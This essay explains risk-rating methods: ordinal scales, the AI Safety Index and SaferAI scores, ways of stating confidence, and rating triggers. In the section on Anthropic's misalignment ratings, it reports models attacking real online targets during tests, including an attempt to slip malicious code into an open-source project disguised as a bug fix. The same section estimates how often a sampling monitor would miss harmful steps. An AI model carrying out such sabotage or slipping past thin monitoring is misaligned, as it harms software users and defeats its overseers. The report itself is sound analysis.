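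The defence works best for screening, where a company with forty risks wants to find the few that deserve a proper estimate. Each band should be ten times as wide as the one before, and the raters should add the band numbers rather than multiply them, because multiplying two quantities means adding their powers of ten. If two risks' sums differ by two or more, the risk with the higher sum has an expected loss at least as large as the other's. For example, a likelihood of 1% to 10% and a loss of $1 million to $10 million give an expected loss between $10,000 and $1 million. A risk one band lower on both scales has a sum two lower and an expected loss between $100 and $10,000. If the sums differ by only one, the risk with the higher sum could be the smaller one, so the raters should estimate both properly before choosing between them.

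### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of summer 2026 combines judgements about nine companies on 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies, though not every reviewer graded every domain.

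A reviewer gives each company one letter grade for a whole domain, without having to score each indicator. The institute sets no fixed weights within a domain. In risk assessment, one reviewer might give the most weight to human uplift trials (experiments on whether a model helps people cause harm) and another to outside testing. In the grading sheets, the institute asks reviewers to apply absolute standards instead of ranking the companies.

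The institute then converts the letter grades into numbers using the American grade-point system, in which A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, and so on down to 0.7 for D- and 0 for F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores to get the company's overall score.

In both steps, most neighbouring letters are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, but F and D- are 0.7 apart, so moving from F to D- adds more than twice as much as moving from C to C+. The second average also gives every domain the same weight, although existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If a reviewer weighed all the indicators in a domain equally, each one in existential safety would count for 1/24 of that reviewer's overall verdict, and each one in information sharing for 1/60.

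The table below gives the published scores and grades beside the results of three other rules. The median and worst grades come from the six published domain letter grades.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Grade if rounded to the nearest letter | Median domain | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Between C and C+ | D+ |
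| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Between F and D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | Between F and D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The published grades fit a rule of rounding down, where a company gets a grade only if its score reaches that grade's number. Rounding to the nearest grade would raise six of the nine. The earlier editions fit the same rule. In the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition, Alibaba Cloud scored 0.98, below the 1.0 needed for a D, and received a D-. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), xAI scored 1.23 and received a D (1.0), although its score was closer to a D+ (1.3).

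Under this rule, small differences can change a grade. OpenAI got a C+ for its score of 2.31 in winter 2025 and a C for 2.28 in summer 2026, 0.02 short of the C+ cut-off. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. Anthropic's 2.66 was 0.04 short of a B-. The institute's report gives OpenAI's 2.28 a C in the grade table but a C+ in the text of the results chapter. The institute's web page for the Index gives numbers only for the whole letters from A to F, so a reader there could not work out where C+ begins.

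Very few grades would have had to change for OpenAI to stay at C+. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them gave OpenAI a C+ instead of a C, the domain score would rise by 0.3 ÷ 5 = 0.06 and the overall score by 0.06 ÷ 6 = 0.01. Two such changes would raise the overall score from 2.28 to 2.30. Also, after the winter edition, which had eight reviewers and 35 indicators, two reviewers left and one joined, and the institute added indicators on serious safety incidents and military use. A fall of 0.03 is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's practices got worse.

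The domain grades changed more, and in both directions. Between the two editions, OpenAI rose from C- to C on current harms and from D to D+ on existential safety. It fell from B to C+ on risk assessment, from C+ to C on governance, and from B to B- on information sharing. These changes almost cancelled out in the overall score. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported the overall letters without the scores, so its readers could see that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a C, but not that OpenAI was much closer to a C+.

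Averaging also lets strength in one domain hide failure in another. Anthropic's D+ on existential safety means a domain score of at least 1.3 and below 1.7. If that score dropped to zero, Anthropic's overall score would fall by less than 0.29, to about 2.4, and the company would still get a C+. A reader who cares mostly about extreme dangers therefore can't rely on the overall grade. Grading by the worst domain would prevent this, but it would give six of the nine companies an F and hide the difference between Meta and Mistral.

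Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt, because the businesses that use them can add their own safety controls. This objection concerns the choice of indicators, so changing how the scores are averaged would not answer it. Axios also notes that several reviewers share strong concerns about advanced AI. A uniformly strict panel would lower every company's grades but might leave the ranking much the same.

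### SaferAI's percentages

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, uses percentages and far more detailed criteria. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They gave each company credit only for what its policy committed it to do, and did not count model documentation or research papers.

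Each criterion is scored 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, and each score has a written definition. For example, 10% means that the company barely acknowledges the point, 25% that it partially addresses the point with limited information, and 50% that it addresses the point moderately but leaves important gaps. The researchers weight each criterion by how important they think it is and take a weighted average within each of four dimensions. The four dimensions count equally towards the overall score. Anthropic scored 26% on risk identification, 21% on risk analysis and evaluation, 41% on risk treatment and 49% on governance, which average to 34%, the highest overall score among the twelve companies. OpenAI was next with 33%, the median was 18% and Cohere was last with 8%.

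Some criteria use the highest component score instead of an average. For example, a company can earn full marks for strong evaluations either by running them itself or by having outsiders run them, so its score is the higher of the two. This makes sense when either method achieves the aim, because an average would lower the score of a company that used only one.

The main advantage of Stelling and colleagues' scores over the Index is that outsiders can check how they were reached. They publish a score, quotations and reasons for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, whereas the Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. A reader who thinks a 25% should be a 50% can change it and recalculate the total.

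The percentages are still ordinal levels with numbers attached. "Moderately addressed" isn't exactly twice as good as "partially addressed", and the researchers concede that reasonable evaluators could disagree about which applies. The method checks whether a policy contains a commitment, so a company could get a good mark for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold far too high. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that a company has removed a third of the risk.

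Small changes to the weights can also reorder companies here. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but if risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by about 21.8% to 21%. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also placed Google DeepMind ahead on safety frameworks, with a C against Meta's C-, although they used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. The two assessments cover different periods, so some of the difference between them may come from revised policies. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, not the rewrite of February 2026. SaferAI also helped to write the policy of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, but that score deserves less weight than one from an uninvolved rater.

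Stelling and colleagues also calculate that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This helps separate what companies have chosen not to do from what nobody in the industry yet does.

### Choosing a method

For a few facts that lead directly to an action, a decision table is usually better than arithmetic. The raters list every combination of facts and choose a level for each one in advance. The invented company could use this one to rate how exposed its customers' data is:

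| Can the agent delete backups? | Does an engineer approve each change? | Level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Low |
| No | No | Moderate |
| Yes | Yes | Moderate |
| Yes | No | High |

With a decision table, raters don't have to assign a point value to each component, such as 2.5 points for access, and a critic can challenge a single row. A table also lets raters treat a missing approval as more serious when the agent can delete backups, while a weighted sum adds the same number of points whether or not it can. But four components with five levels each would need a table of 5⁴ = 625 rows, and few people would think carefully about every row.

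Medians suit a panel whose members all rate the same thing. If six reviewers give a company a C and one gives it an F, the average is 1.71, which is a C- under the Index's cut-offs, while the median stays at C. The median protects the result from one eccentric or strategic reviewer, though the reviewers should still report how far they disagreed. The median is a poor way to combine ratings of different risks, because a single severe risk among several mild ones would not affect it.

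Publishing a profile (all the component ratings, with no total) works well when readers care about different things. A regulator may care about existential safety, while an engineer considering a job at the company may care more about protection for whistleblowers. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes seven criteria for judging companies' safety policies, each with its own grade from A to F. A profile is harder to take in than a total. The Index has 54 domain grades, and if the institute published only those, journalists would probably invent their own totals. When an organisation needs a total, it should print the profile beside it and check whether other reasonable weights would change the ranking.

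Estimating probabilities takes the most work, but it is the best choice when the company has data and must decide how much to spend. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) uses this approach for security risks, with a tool based on attack trees (diagrams of the steps an attacker could take).

The invented company could break its own risk into steps in the same way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent runs a destructive command this year, a 10% chance that the engineer misses it and a 5% chance that the backups then fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of permanent loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%. But if half of the destructive commands would also wipe the backups, their chance of failing rises to just over 50%, and the chance of permanent loss rises to about 1%. The raters need to check whether one event could defeat several safeguards before they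 multiply the probabilities.

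## Stating confidence separately from the level

Suppose the invented company is about to release a new version of its coding agent. Its raters judge the risk of at least $10 million of damage to outsiders within 12 months to be low, which on the company's scale means a chance of 0.1% to just under 1%. One rater adds that she isn't very confident. Her manager can't act on that remark until she explains it, because people use "confidence" to mean at least four different things.

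### What "confidence" can mean

The rater might mean that "low" could easily be the wrong level. She can express that as a probability, such as a 50% chance that the true risk lies in the "low" band. This probability depends partly on where the company drew the boundaries between levels. If a boundary sits at 1% and excellent data put the chance of damage between 0.9% and 1.1%, she has only about an even chance of picking the right level, even though she knows a great deal about the agent. If a single band ran from 0% to 50%, she could be almost certain of the level without looking at any evidence.

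She might mean the quality of the evidence. The company ran 400 test tasks, but its own engineers wrote all of them, and none involved anything like a customer's messy ten-year-old database.

Low confidence might also mean that the raters disagree. Agreement is reassuring only if people reached it separately. Five raters who choose "low" after reading the same test report share one piece of evidence. If an outside tester, an insurer and a customer's security team each looked at different data and chose "low", their agreement would count for much more.

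She might also mean that new evidence could easily change her mind. Suppose the new agent ran destructive commands in 6 of 400 test tasks, while the previous version did so in 60 of 4,000. Both rates are 1.5%. Each version then runs another 400 tasks and issues a destructive command in 20 of them. The new agent's rate rises to 26 in 800, or 3.25%, while the previous version's rises only to 80 in 4,400, or about 1.8%. The same new results change the new agent's estimate much more because it was based on fewer tasks.

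A judgement based on poor evidence can still be stable, though. Raters know little about catastrophes that have never happened, but a rater may reasonably expect to hold the same view next year if no feasible test would settle the question.

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) distinguish confidence from the probability of an event and divide confidence into three parts: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and the responsiveness of the judgement to new information. They want intelligence analysts to report these separately instead of combining them in one word. A manager with unreliable evidence should check the sources, and one facing a wide range of opinion should hear from people at both ends. If new information could soon shift the estimate, it may be better to delay the release by a month. In Friedman and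 Zeckhauser's experiments, all three parts affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions.

### How climate scientists, spies and health officials do it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has the best-known system for rating confidence. Under its 2010 guidance note, authors rate the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate the agreement as low, medium or high. These ratings form a grid of nine cells. The authors then pick one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence increases with stronger evidence and greater agreement, but the IPCC doesn't fix a level for every cell, so two groups of authors could place a finding in the same cell and still report different confidence levels.

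The IPCC has a separate scale for likelihood, on which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "unlikely" means at most 33%. Authors use it only when they can estimate a probability, and normally only for findings in which they have high or very high confidence.

A confidence rating can mean different things depending on how the scale defines confidence. In the IPCC's 2007 assessment, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct and "low confidence" meant about 2 in 10, so an author with low confidence thought the finding was probably wrong. Since 2010, "low confidence" has meant that the evidence is weak or that experts disagree, and the IPCC tells authors not to interpret confidence as a probability.

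The invented company's raters could apply the grid in a few minutes. They have only one kind of test, which the company wrote itself, so the evidence is limited. Three of the five raters chose "low", one chose "very low" and one chose "moderate", so agreement is medium. They would report a low risk with low confidence, followed by "limited evidence, medium agreement". That phrase is the most useful part of the report, because it shows the manager that the company should pay for more tests rather than ask for more discussion among the raters. Agreement deserves less weight here than in climate science, because these five raters share an employer, while hundreds of IPCC authors draw on thousands of papers from competing groups.

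American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which has seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). Analysts also state how confident they are in the basis for a judgement, considering the quantity and quality of their sources and how well they understand the topic. They must explain where the uncertainty comes from, and they must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

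Stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence can mislead readers. A hurried reader of "We have low confidence that an attack is very likely" could conclude that an attack is unlikely, when the analyst believes it is very likely but has weak evidence. Two sentences avoid the problem: "An attack is very likely. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it depends on a single source." In January 2025 the CIA assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one. Anyone who remembers only the comparison or only the confidence level will come away with the wrong impression.

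The invented company can follow the directive's rule of stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, but it can't use the directive's likelihood bands, because the lowest starts at 1% and most of the company's risks fall below that. Its raters could write: "The chance of $10 million of damage within 12 months is between 0.1% and 1%. We have low confidence in this estimate, because our own engineers wrote all the tests and we have no logs from customers."

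The World Health Organization's rapid risk assessments are closer to what an AI company faces, because officials have to make them in the first days of an outbreak, when information is poor. A team begins with a specific question, such as how likely the disease is to spread to neighbouring countries. It then assesses the hazard (the disease itself), the exposure (who might catch it) and the context (for example, whether local hospitals can cope). To get an overall level, the team combines likelihood and consequences in a risk matrix, which has all the weaknesses of such grids. The team also rates its confidence. Under the WHO's 2012 manual, this rating depends on the reliability, completeness and quality of the information and on the assumptions the team had to make.

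In its published assessments, the WHO typically rates the overall risk nationally, regionally and globally, and rates its confidence in the available information for each. An AI company could easily do the same for each use of an agent. The invented company logs everything the agent does when its own engineers use it, but sees almost nothing of what the agent does for customers. It could therefore have high confidence in its rating for internal use and low confidence in its rating for customer use, even if it rated both risks "low". A single confidence rating for the whole agent would hide this difference.

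No such system is standard in AI. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment that people often compare to the IPCC's work, mostly describes gaps in the evidence in prose. Prose can explain a gap better than a label can, but it gives readers no quick way to compare how well the evidence supports different findings.

### A distribution over levels

Words such as "low confidence" can't be used in a calculation, but a rater can express the same doubt as a distribution over levels, giving each level a probability of being the right one. One practical method is to give each rater 20 counters, worth 5% each, to divide among the four levels. To calculate with the result, the invented company also needs a representative chance of damage for each level. It uses 0.03%, 0.3%, 3% and 30%, which lie near the middle of its bands if each step up the scale means ten times the risk.

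Suppose the company has two agents, one that outside testers have studied for a year and the new one with its 400 test tasks.

| Level | Representative chance of damage | Well-studied agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.03% | 15% | 25% |
| Low | 0.3% | 80% | 50% |
| Moderate | 3% | 5% | 20% |
| High | 30% | 0% | 5% |
| Overall chance of damage | | 0.39% | 2.3% |

To get the overall chance, the raters multiply each level's representative chance by the probability they give that level, then add the results. For the well-studied agent, this is 0.15 × 0.03% + 0.80 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 3%, or about 0.39%. For the new agent, it is 0.25 × 0.03% + 0.50 × 0.3% + 0.20 × 3% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 2.3%.

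"Low" is both the most likely level and the median level for both agents, but the new agent's overall chance of 2.3% falls in the company's "moderate" band. That is almost six times the well-studied agent's chance, even though the raters think the new agent is more likely to be in the "very low" band. The difference comes mainly from the 5% probability they give to "high" for the new agent, which contributes 1.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds of its total. Each level is about ten times as dangerous as the one below, so a small probability of a high level can add more to the overall chance than a large probability of a low one.

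The result therefore depends heavily on the 5% the raters put on "high", a number they can hardly defend. If they moved all of it to "low", the overall chance would drop to about 0.8% and the agent would rate as low. If they left just 1% on "high", the chance would be about 1.1% and the agent would still rate as moderate. Few people can tell a 1% suspicion from a 0% one, and raters with only 20 counters can't express the difference. Still, the company can use the calculation to see where its doubt matters. Arguing about whether the agent is "low" or "very low" would be a waste of time, since even moving the whole 25% from "very low" to "low" would add less than 0.1 percentage points.

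The distribution also lets us estimate how much finding out more is worth in dollars. Suppose the damage would be exactly $10 million, and having an engineer approve every change would cost $100,000 a year and remove the whole risk. The expected damage is about $39,000 a year for the well-studied agent and about $226,000 for the new one, so the approvals are worth their cost only for the new agent.

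If a perfect study revealed the true level before the company decided, the company would buy approvals only for a moderate or high level. For the new agent, the expected cost would fall from $100,000 to 0.25 × $3,000 + 0.50 × $30,000 + 0.25 × $100,000, or $40,750, so the study is worth up to $59,250. By the same calculation, a study of the well-studied agent is worth at most $10,000. A manager who saw only the rating "low" for both agents would have no reason to spend more on studying one than the other.

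When several people rate a risk, the company should keep their individual distributions as well as the average. If half the panel is sure the risk is very low and the other half is sure it is moderate, the average looks the same as if every rater considered the two levels equally likely. A conversation might settle the disagreement between confident raters, because somebody probably knows something the others don't, but it is unlikely to help if every rater is undecided.

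### Anthropic's misalignment ratings

Anthropic's successive ratings of misalignment risk show what can happen when a developer lets its confidence affect the level it assigns. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, it rated the risk from its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

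Readers could tell from the extra words in April that the risk had risen within a level. Anthropic also wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards "if we are to keep risks low", directly after rating the risk as *very* low. The two labels were evidently easy to mix up. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that rated the alignment risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June.

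Anthropic moved the rating to "low" in its August 2026 risk report, and the system card for Mythos 5.1 later repeated it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* attributes the move to recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a cybersecurity blog, traces it mainly to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In late July, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times, using several models with internet access. In ten of the runs, models took action against real targets online. Mythos 5, running without its usual safeguards, took 17 of the 19 actions, including an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project under cover of a genuine bug fix. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its rating.

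After these incidents, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" out of caution, because its uncertainty had increased. It wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old designation, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A reader who sees only the two labels would naturally assume that Anthropic had found its models to be more dangerous.

In the same report, Anthropic left the risk from automated AI research at "low" and reduced its confidence instead of raising the level. According to Axios, it wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before because its most concrete tests no longer register increases in its models' abilities. In the misalignment chapter, it also holds one of its eight claims "with less confidence" than another. It could therefore have kept the misalignment rating at "very low" and reported the greater uncertainty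 as reduced confidence. A reader comparing the two August ratings would need to know that greater uncertainty raised the level for misalignment but not for automated research.

Anthropic's own claims give a simpler reason to doubt that "very low" was still available. Anthropic claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, in which somebody plants bad behaviour in a model, is low. As thezvi points out, this sets a minimum for the overall rating, because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. If "low" means the same thing in both places, this claim rules out "very low" without any appeal to caution. Thezvi notes that the levels have no strict definitions, so an outsider can't settle the matter. He would call the risk at least low and is inclined towards "medium".

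The labels in the sequence also don't all measure the same thing. Anthropic called the threat "sabotage" in its February risk report and "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August. The main models also changed, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5 and an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2. Some of the movement between labels could therefore come from new models, new wording or new doubts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report.

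Anthropic had good reasons to be less certain. Much of its case depends on the absence of warning signs, which is informative only if Anthropic would have noticed them. In late July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, which it found by having AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic (2026) later reported that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Thezvi objects that Anthropic had overlooked the first three until similar trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look.

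The coverage of the company's everyday monitoring varies just as widely. An AI monitor checks 25% of the potentially consequential actions that models take through Anthropic's most common coding tools, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic in which models use tools. If a model took ten harmful steps and the monitor sampled each one independently, the chance of checking at least one would be about 94% at the higher rate (1 − 0.75¹⁰) and about 2% at the lower one (1 − 0.998¹⁰). The monitor might also fail to recognise a sampled step as harmful. A clean record is therefore decent evidence of safety for the coding tools but almost none for the thinly sampled traffic, a difference that an overall rating of "very low" or "low" can't convey.

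### Should uncertainty raise the level?

Supporters of raising the level can point out that arithmetic alone raises the new agent's level. Its raters think "low" is the most likely level, but the overall chance of damage is 2.3%. A company that publishes "low" for this agent reports the most probable case and leaves out the cases that cause most of the expected harm, which an insurer would include when setting a premium.

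Uncertainty about the argument itself has the same effect. Suppose a careful safety case concludes that a risk is 0.05% a year, which the invented company would rate as very low. If there is a 5% chance that the case contains a serious mistake, and the risk would then be 3%, the overall risk is 0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 3%, or about 0.2%. The company would rate that as low, and about three-quarters of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Thezvi makes this argument about Anthropic's August report. He writes that even if he found every claim in it broadly convincing, he would still choose "low" because the whole model of the risk might be wrong. The report made him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments.

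In February, Anthropic rated one of its risks from chemical and biological weapons as "very low". It later found that from May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on its models could use them without the filters that block dangerous biology, which it had believed were in place. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught. A review of stored conversations found no sign of worrying misuse, but Anthropic still revised the rating to "low". The rating changed because a fact it relied on was false, not because anyone found a flaw in the reasoning.

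Raising the level when evidence is thin also gives developers a reason to look for problems. A developer that skips an expensive test can still publish a rating of "low" if thin evidence affects only a note about confidence. But if thin evidence raises the level, and the higher level triggers costly safeguards, the developer can save money by running the test.

The best argument against raising the level to reflect lower confidence is that readers can't tell from the new level what the company should do. The company needs better safeguards if the danger has grown, but it may need better tests first if its knowledge has become less reliable. A move from "very low" to "low" could mean either, and readers of the August report had to read beyond the label to find out which. Raising the level can also make later comparisons misleading. If the incidents turn out to have an innocent explanation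 and Anthropic returns to "very low", the change will suggest that the company made its models safer.

Raising a level for caution is also hard to do consistently, because raters must judge how much extra uncertainty deserves one step and how much deserves two. If they have already included the bad cases in their estimate, adding a step counts the same uncertainty twice. A manager who then adds her own margin counts it a third time. Uncertainty can also lower the overall estimate. If raters were certain that an agent belonged in the "high" band, its representative chance of damage would be 30%. If they were 70% sure of "high", 25% sure of "moderate" and 5% sure of "low", the overall chance would be about 22%, so adding a step for doubt would move the rating in the wrong direction.

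The most sensible rule is to set the level from the overall chance and print the confidence beside it. Thin evidence can then raise the level only by leading raters to give more probability to the worse levels. If the company wants to be more cautious, it can change its rules for action, for instance by requiring an engineer's approval for any low-rated agent until outside testers have examined it. This keeps the extra caution out of the rating, so the manager can see which part of her response comes from the estimate and which from policy.

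A weakness of this rule is that the probabilities are guesses when the evidence is thin. But leaving them out doesn't remove the guesswork, because a rater who writes only "low" for the new agent has also guessed how likely the worse levels are, without reporting it. For a catastrophe with no past cases, the raters may be unable to defend even a rough distribution. They should then give the most likely level, say that they can't estimate an overall chance, and name the worst level they can't rule out.

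For the new agent, the company could publish this:

> The risk is moderate. We estimate about a 2.3% chance of $10 million of damage to outsiders within 12 months. We have low confidence in this level because our only evidence is 400 tests that we wrote ourselves, and the five raters did not all agree. We think the most likely risk level is "low", but we give a 5% chance to "high", and that possibility accounts for about two-thirds of the 2.3%.

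If the raters later move that 5% to "low" because of evidence in customers' logs, the overall chance falls to about 0.8% and the rating falls to low. The company should then explain that it has learned more about the agent, since the agent is no safer than before.

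## Explaining what would raise or lower the score

The invented company has rated its new coding agent's risk as moderate, and a manager asks why it isn't low. One rater replies that nobody outside the company has tested the agent, which is a reason for the present level based on what the company knows today. Another replies that the rating will fall if an outside test in March finds nothing wrong. That result would be a trigger, an observation that would change the level later.

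Justifying a score and explaining what would change it are separate tasks, though people often run them together. A rater might argue convincingly for "moderate" without saying what would change her rating, which leaves her free to explain away whatever happens next. She might also list five triggers for changing the score without giving any reason to think that "moderate" is right today.

### Defending the present level

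Doctors who write treatment guidelines use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate and justify how certain they are about a treatment's effect, on four levels from "very low" to "high". The levels describe the evidence, not the size of the effect, so certainty can be "high" for a drug that barely works if the evidence for that is strong.

Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts with a rating of high. Evidence from observational studies, which compare people who happened to get the treatment with people who didn't, starts with a rating of low. Raters can then lower the rating for five reasons or raise it for three. The last column below shows what each reason might look like for the coding agent.

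| Reason | In medicine | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lower: risk of bias | Flaws in the study's design favour one result | The engineers who built the agent also score its tests |
| Lower: inconsistency | Studies find different effects and nobody can explain why | The agent passes one team's tests and fails another's |
| Lower: indirectness | The patients or treatments differ from those in question | The test databases are much tidier than customers' databases |
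| Lower: imprecision | Too few patients or events | The agent ran only six destructive commands in 400 tasks |
| Lower: publication bias | Researchers may have left bad results unpublished | Teams may report only the tests that the agent passed |
| Raise: large effect | The effect is too large for bias to explain easily | A new permission check cuts failures from 30% to 1% |
| Raise: dose and response | Larger doses have larger effects | Failures rise steadily as the agent gets more access |
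| Raise: opposing bias | Known biases should have hidden the effect, but it still appears | The new agent fails less often than the old one despite harder tasks |

Applying each reason takes judgement. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) is entirely about inconsistency, and *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) is entirely about indirectness. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers bias and the reasons for raising a rating. According to this article, whether a few badly run studies should lower the rating depends on how much weight they carry and whether their results differ from those of the better studies.

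Suppose a drug company pays for the only published trial of its new heart drug. Of 100 patients on the drug, 4 have a heart attack, compared with 8 of 100 on a placebo, so the drug seems to halve the risk. The trial is randomised, so the rating starts at high. But the 95% confidence interval runs from an 84% reduction in risk to a 61% increase. A trial would need about 1,100 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving, and this one had 200. The raters therefore lower the rating two levels for imprecision, to low. They also suspect that the company ran other small trials and published only this one, so they lower it one more level, to very low.

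Clarity Research's question-and-answer page *Core GRADE* gives raters several ways to reach "very low" for a small single study. They can lower the rating by three levels for imprecision alone, or combine imprecision with concerns about bias or unpublished studies. If they have two concerns and neither is serious enough to justify lowering the rating by itself, they can lower it by one level for both together. Raters who treat each concern as a yes-or-no question can't do this. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision* lists such yes-or-no decisions among the common problems with GRADE ratings, along with ignoring whether the sample is big enough.

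The main benefit of GRADE is that a critic can challenge a single step. If a trial registry shows that the drug company ran no other trials, the last reduction is no longer justified and the rating returns to low. Raters make this easy by printing their reasons for each change beside the certainty level, in the tables that HIFA's *BMJ* (2025) summarises.

The invented company can use the eight reasons to defend its confidence rating, though it has no agreed starting level like the one for randomised trials. Its raters can defend the risk level by showing how much their judgement would have to change to reach each neighbouring level. They gave "high" a 5% chance of being the right level, and their overall chance of damage is 2.3%. The overall chance would fall below 1%, the boundary of "low", if they cut the 5% on "high" to under 0.8% and moved the difference to "low". It would rise above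 10% if they raised the 5% to about 31%.

The raters can use those two gaps to explain the rating briefly. They chose "moderate" over "low" because the agent ran six destructive commands in tests that its own makers wrote, and on that evidence they can't put the probability of a high risk below 1%. They stopped short of "high" because engineers review the agent's work and would probably catch most destructive commands. The manager can see that "moderate" is much closer to "low" than to "high" here, and she can dispute either reason.

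### Naming what would change it

Credit-rating agencies list the assumptions behind a rating separately from the developments that could change it. For example, Fitch Ratings' *Fitch Revises Telekom Austria Outlook to Stable Affirms IDR at A* (2025) lists assumptions such as low single-digit revenue growth in one part. Another part, headed "rating sensitivities", lists developments that could lead Fitch to lower or raise the rating.

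Fitch could lower its view of Telekom Austria's own strength, leaving aside support from its parent company, if net debt exceeds 1.5 times yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation "on a sustained basis". A company with €2 billion a year in such earnings would exceed the limit with net debt above €3 billion, which any lender with the accounts could roughly check. A company can borrow heavily for a few months and then repay without meeting this condition, but lenders can't tell how many months are too many.

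Fitch also adjusts the size of a trigger to the borrower. Fitch Ratings' *Fitch Upgrades NET4GAS's IDR*, about a Czech gas pipeline company, lists net debt above 7 times a different measure of cash earnings among the factors that could lead to a downgrade. An AI company could likewise set a stricter trigger for an agent that handles hospital records than for one that tidies test code.

Triggers are harder to use when they don't include a threshold. According to RMF24's *Rating Polski. Fitch potwierdza negatywną perspektywę*, Fitch might take negative action on Poland's rating if the government fails to reduce its deficits. It could move the outlook from negative back to stable if debt grows more slowly relative to the economy. Fitch expected a deficit of 6.9% of GDP in 2026 and 6.7% in 2027. A reader can tell that a deficit of 3% would help, but not whether 6% would be enough to avoid negative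 action.

Vague timing causes a similar problem. In June 2026, Fitch Ratings announced in *Fitch Changes Global Sovereigns Sector Outlook to ‘Deteriorating’ on Iran War Impact* (2026) that "a rapid end" to the war between the US and Iran could return the outlook for governments' credit to neutral. Fitch set a neutral outlook for 2027 on 24 November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Fitch sets neutral global sovereign outlook for 2027* (2026), but the forecast behind it assumed only a tentative easing of tensions. Fitch never specified what "rapid" meant or how much peace it required, so nobody can tell whether the June trigger changed the outlook.

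AI companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) have a comparable duty. They must explain to the EU's AI Office why their model's risks are acceptable and state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, they must update their report.

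The Code also covers developments the company did not list. A company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has seriously weakened its justification, such as a near miss involving a similar model or evidence that its tests were misleading. If the company weakens the justification by changing a model, for instance by giving it new tools, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

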